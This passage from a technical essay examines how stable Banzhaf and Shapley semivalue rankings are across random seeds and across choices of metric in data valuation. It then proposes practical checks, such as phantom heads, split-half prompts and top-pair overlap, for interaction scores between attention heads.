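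Li and Yu also ran larger experiments, with 1,000 or 2,000 training examples, 20% of the labels flipped and ten random seeds. They tried 21 values of p from 0 to 1 on each dataset. The table shows five of the 20 datasets they report results for. The rank correlations are averages over the 45 pairs of seeds.

| Dataset | Most consistent p | Rank correlation at that p | Banzhaf | Shapley | Best p for finding wrong labels |
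|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| phoneme | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| letter | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| gas | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The plain Banzhaf value gave the most consistent ranking on only one of the 20 datasets, letter. The best p was below one half on 16 datasets and above it on three. Li and Yu conclude that no weighting is best everywhere. Their results don't help much with picking p in advance, because they report the best of 21 values after the fact, which flatters the weighted index, and because the noise in these experiments was more complicated than their model. (On phoneme, the model fitted to ten examples predicted 0.53, and the best value with 1,000 examples was 0.85.)

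Banzhaf was more consistent than Shapley on all 20 datasets, but the estimators differed here too. Each method had 400,000 training runs. With 1,000 examples, sample reuse used all 400,000 runs to estimate every Banzhaf value, while the permutation method that Li and Yu used for Shapley measured only about 400 contributions per example.

Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a score that ignored the data would be the same on every run. The last column of the table shows the difference. On 2dplanes, p = 0.8 gave the most repeatable ranking, but p = 0.05 was best at finding the wrong labels.

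### Changing the metric

Rankings can also shift without randomness when a researcher replaces one reasonable output measure with another. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, scored training examples twice, once with the trained model's accuracy as the value function and once with its F1 score. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair of examples keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses.

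| Dataset | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Titanic | 0.94 | −0.19 |
| Credit | 0.87 | −0.47 |
| Heart | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Wind | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| CPU | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Pol | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Banzhaf scores were more stable than Shapley scores on seven of the eight datasets. On the Credit dataset, the Shapley rankings under the two metrics were negatively correlated.

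Tamine and colleagues explain this by computing, for each coalition size, the covariance, across examples, between an example's contributions to the two metrics. Assuming that contributions at different sizes are uncorrelated, the two sets of scores correlate strongly when the semivalue puts its weight on sizes where this covariance is large. On Titanic, the covariance is largest for mid-sized coalitions and declines towards both ends, so Banzhaf, which weights mid-sized coalitions most heavily, gives the more stable scores. On Breast, the covariance is high at every size, and the semivalues hardly differ in stability.

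So the stability came from the weight on mid-sized coalitions, and equal weighting may not help where those coalitions behave differently. This is a concern for attention heads. A model trained on half of a training set usually still does something like the task, but a network without half of its heads may not do the task at all, and its accuracy and logit difference could then change in unrelated ways. A researcher who has saved the outputs can check this without new runs by computing scores for both measures from the same set of masks.

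Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, report less favourable results for Banzhaf. They changed the value function in three ways. Shapley rankings were especially unstable when they changed how the function treats very small coalitions, which fits the explanation by coalition size. Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings when they applied a monotonic transformation to the function's output or changed the relative weight of different kinds of errors. Depending on the dataset and the change, between 2% and 5% of examples moved into or out of the lowest-ranked 10%, the group that a data filter might delete.

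### The evidence on interaction scores and network components

All of these experiments score single training examples, but in an appendix Li and Yu extend their theorem to interaction scores for groups of any size. So the same p is optimal for pairs and for single players under Kronecker noise. The variance argument above also covers pairs of attention heads, because it depends only on the weights and on the errors being independent.

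A short literature search turned up no experiment that tests coalition weightings against noise for interaction scores or for the components of a network. The results on training data are weak evidence about these cases because the noise is different. Retraining a model gives every subset its own random error, and equal weighting has its advantage when errors are of this kind. An ablation study with fixed prompts and mean ablation has almost no such error. Its main uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, which affects all the runs together.

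The closest experiment, by Aghilar and colleagues, used five random seeds on ten GPT-2 heads, but it reports extremes over contexts instead of averages and doesn't compare weightings. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* is more typical of current practice, since even its AlphaMed-8B result comes from a single measurement. It also warns that the ratio of the interaction to the sum of the separate effects is unstable and becomes very large when that sum is close to zero.

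### Checks to run on a set of scores

A first check is to measure σ by running 20 coalitions five times each, with new donors and newly sampled answers each time. These 100 runs give a usable estimate. The coalitions should include lightly and heavily ablated ones, since the noise may grow with the amount of ablation. If σ is small compared with the variation between coalitions, sampling error and the choice of prompts are the larger problems.

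Random masks also let the researcher test for chance findings without running the network again. The researcher adds a few columns of coin tosses to the masks, as if they were extra heads. These phantom heads have no effect on the network, so their true interaction with any real head is zero. Ten phantom heads and 96 real heads make 960 such pairs, and the spread of their estimated scores shows how large a score can get by chance. Any surrogate model should be fitted with the phantom columns included.

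Repeating the whole analysis with new seeds, including new masks, donors and surrogate fits, shows how much the result depends on random choices in the method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats a procedure for finding the important parts of an image classifier 40 times for each of 100 image classes, with 1,000 random masks each time, which is more than most researchers need. It then compares every pair of results. The average overlap, meaning the number of components in both results divided by the number in at least one, was 0.973. It was this high partly because the method leaves borderline components undecided instead of forcing them into a list of fixed length. Researchers can do the same with interaction scores by labeling a pair as synergistic or redundant only if the sign of its score holds in nearly all repetitions, and leaving the other pairs undecided.

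Testing whether scores depend on the choice of prompts requires new prompts, not just new seeds. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) runs this test for circuits by drawing four separate sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and comparing the connections found in each. It keeps different sentence templates apart because they activate different circuits. Mixing templates could make a pair of heads' joint effect look noisy when it has one stable value for each template. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that resampling the prompts with replacement changed circuits more than paraphrasing them did. Circuits also varied more in Llama-3.2 than in GPT-2 small, so stable results in a small model don't guarantee stable results in a larger one.

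A researcher who saves the output for each prompt can check the stability of interaction scores without extra runs by dividing the prompts into two random halves and computing the scores for each half. If the two sets of scores correlate at r, the expected correlation between two sets of prompts of the original size is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.6 between halves corresponds to 0.75 for full sets. If both halves use the same masks, however, they share the sampling error, which makes their correlation too high. Using different masks for the two halves avoids this, but each half then needs its own runs.

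Most pairs have scores close to zero and their order is arbitrary, so a rank correlation over all 4,560 pairs can be low even if the important pairs are stable. The overlap between the top 20 pairs on each list is more informative. If two lists share 12 pairs, they contain 28 different pairs between them, and the overlap is 12/28, or 0.43. Two random lists would share fewer than 0.1 pairs on average, so 12 is far above chance, but eight of the 20 pairs on each list would still be missing from the other.

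Agreement between repeated runs is also the right baseline for comparing weightings. If Banzhaf rankings from two runs have a correlation of 0.70, a correlation of 0.65 between a Banzhaf and a Shapley ranking is hardly evidence that the weighting matters. If the two runs instead have a correlation of 0.95, the same 0.65 means that the two indices rank the pairs differently.
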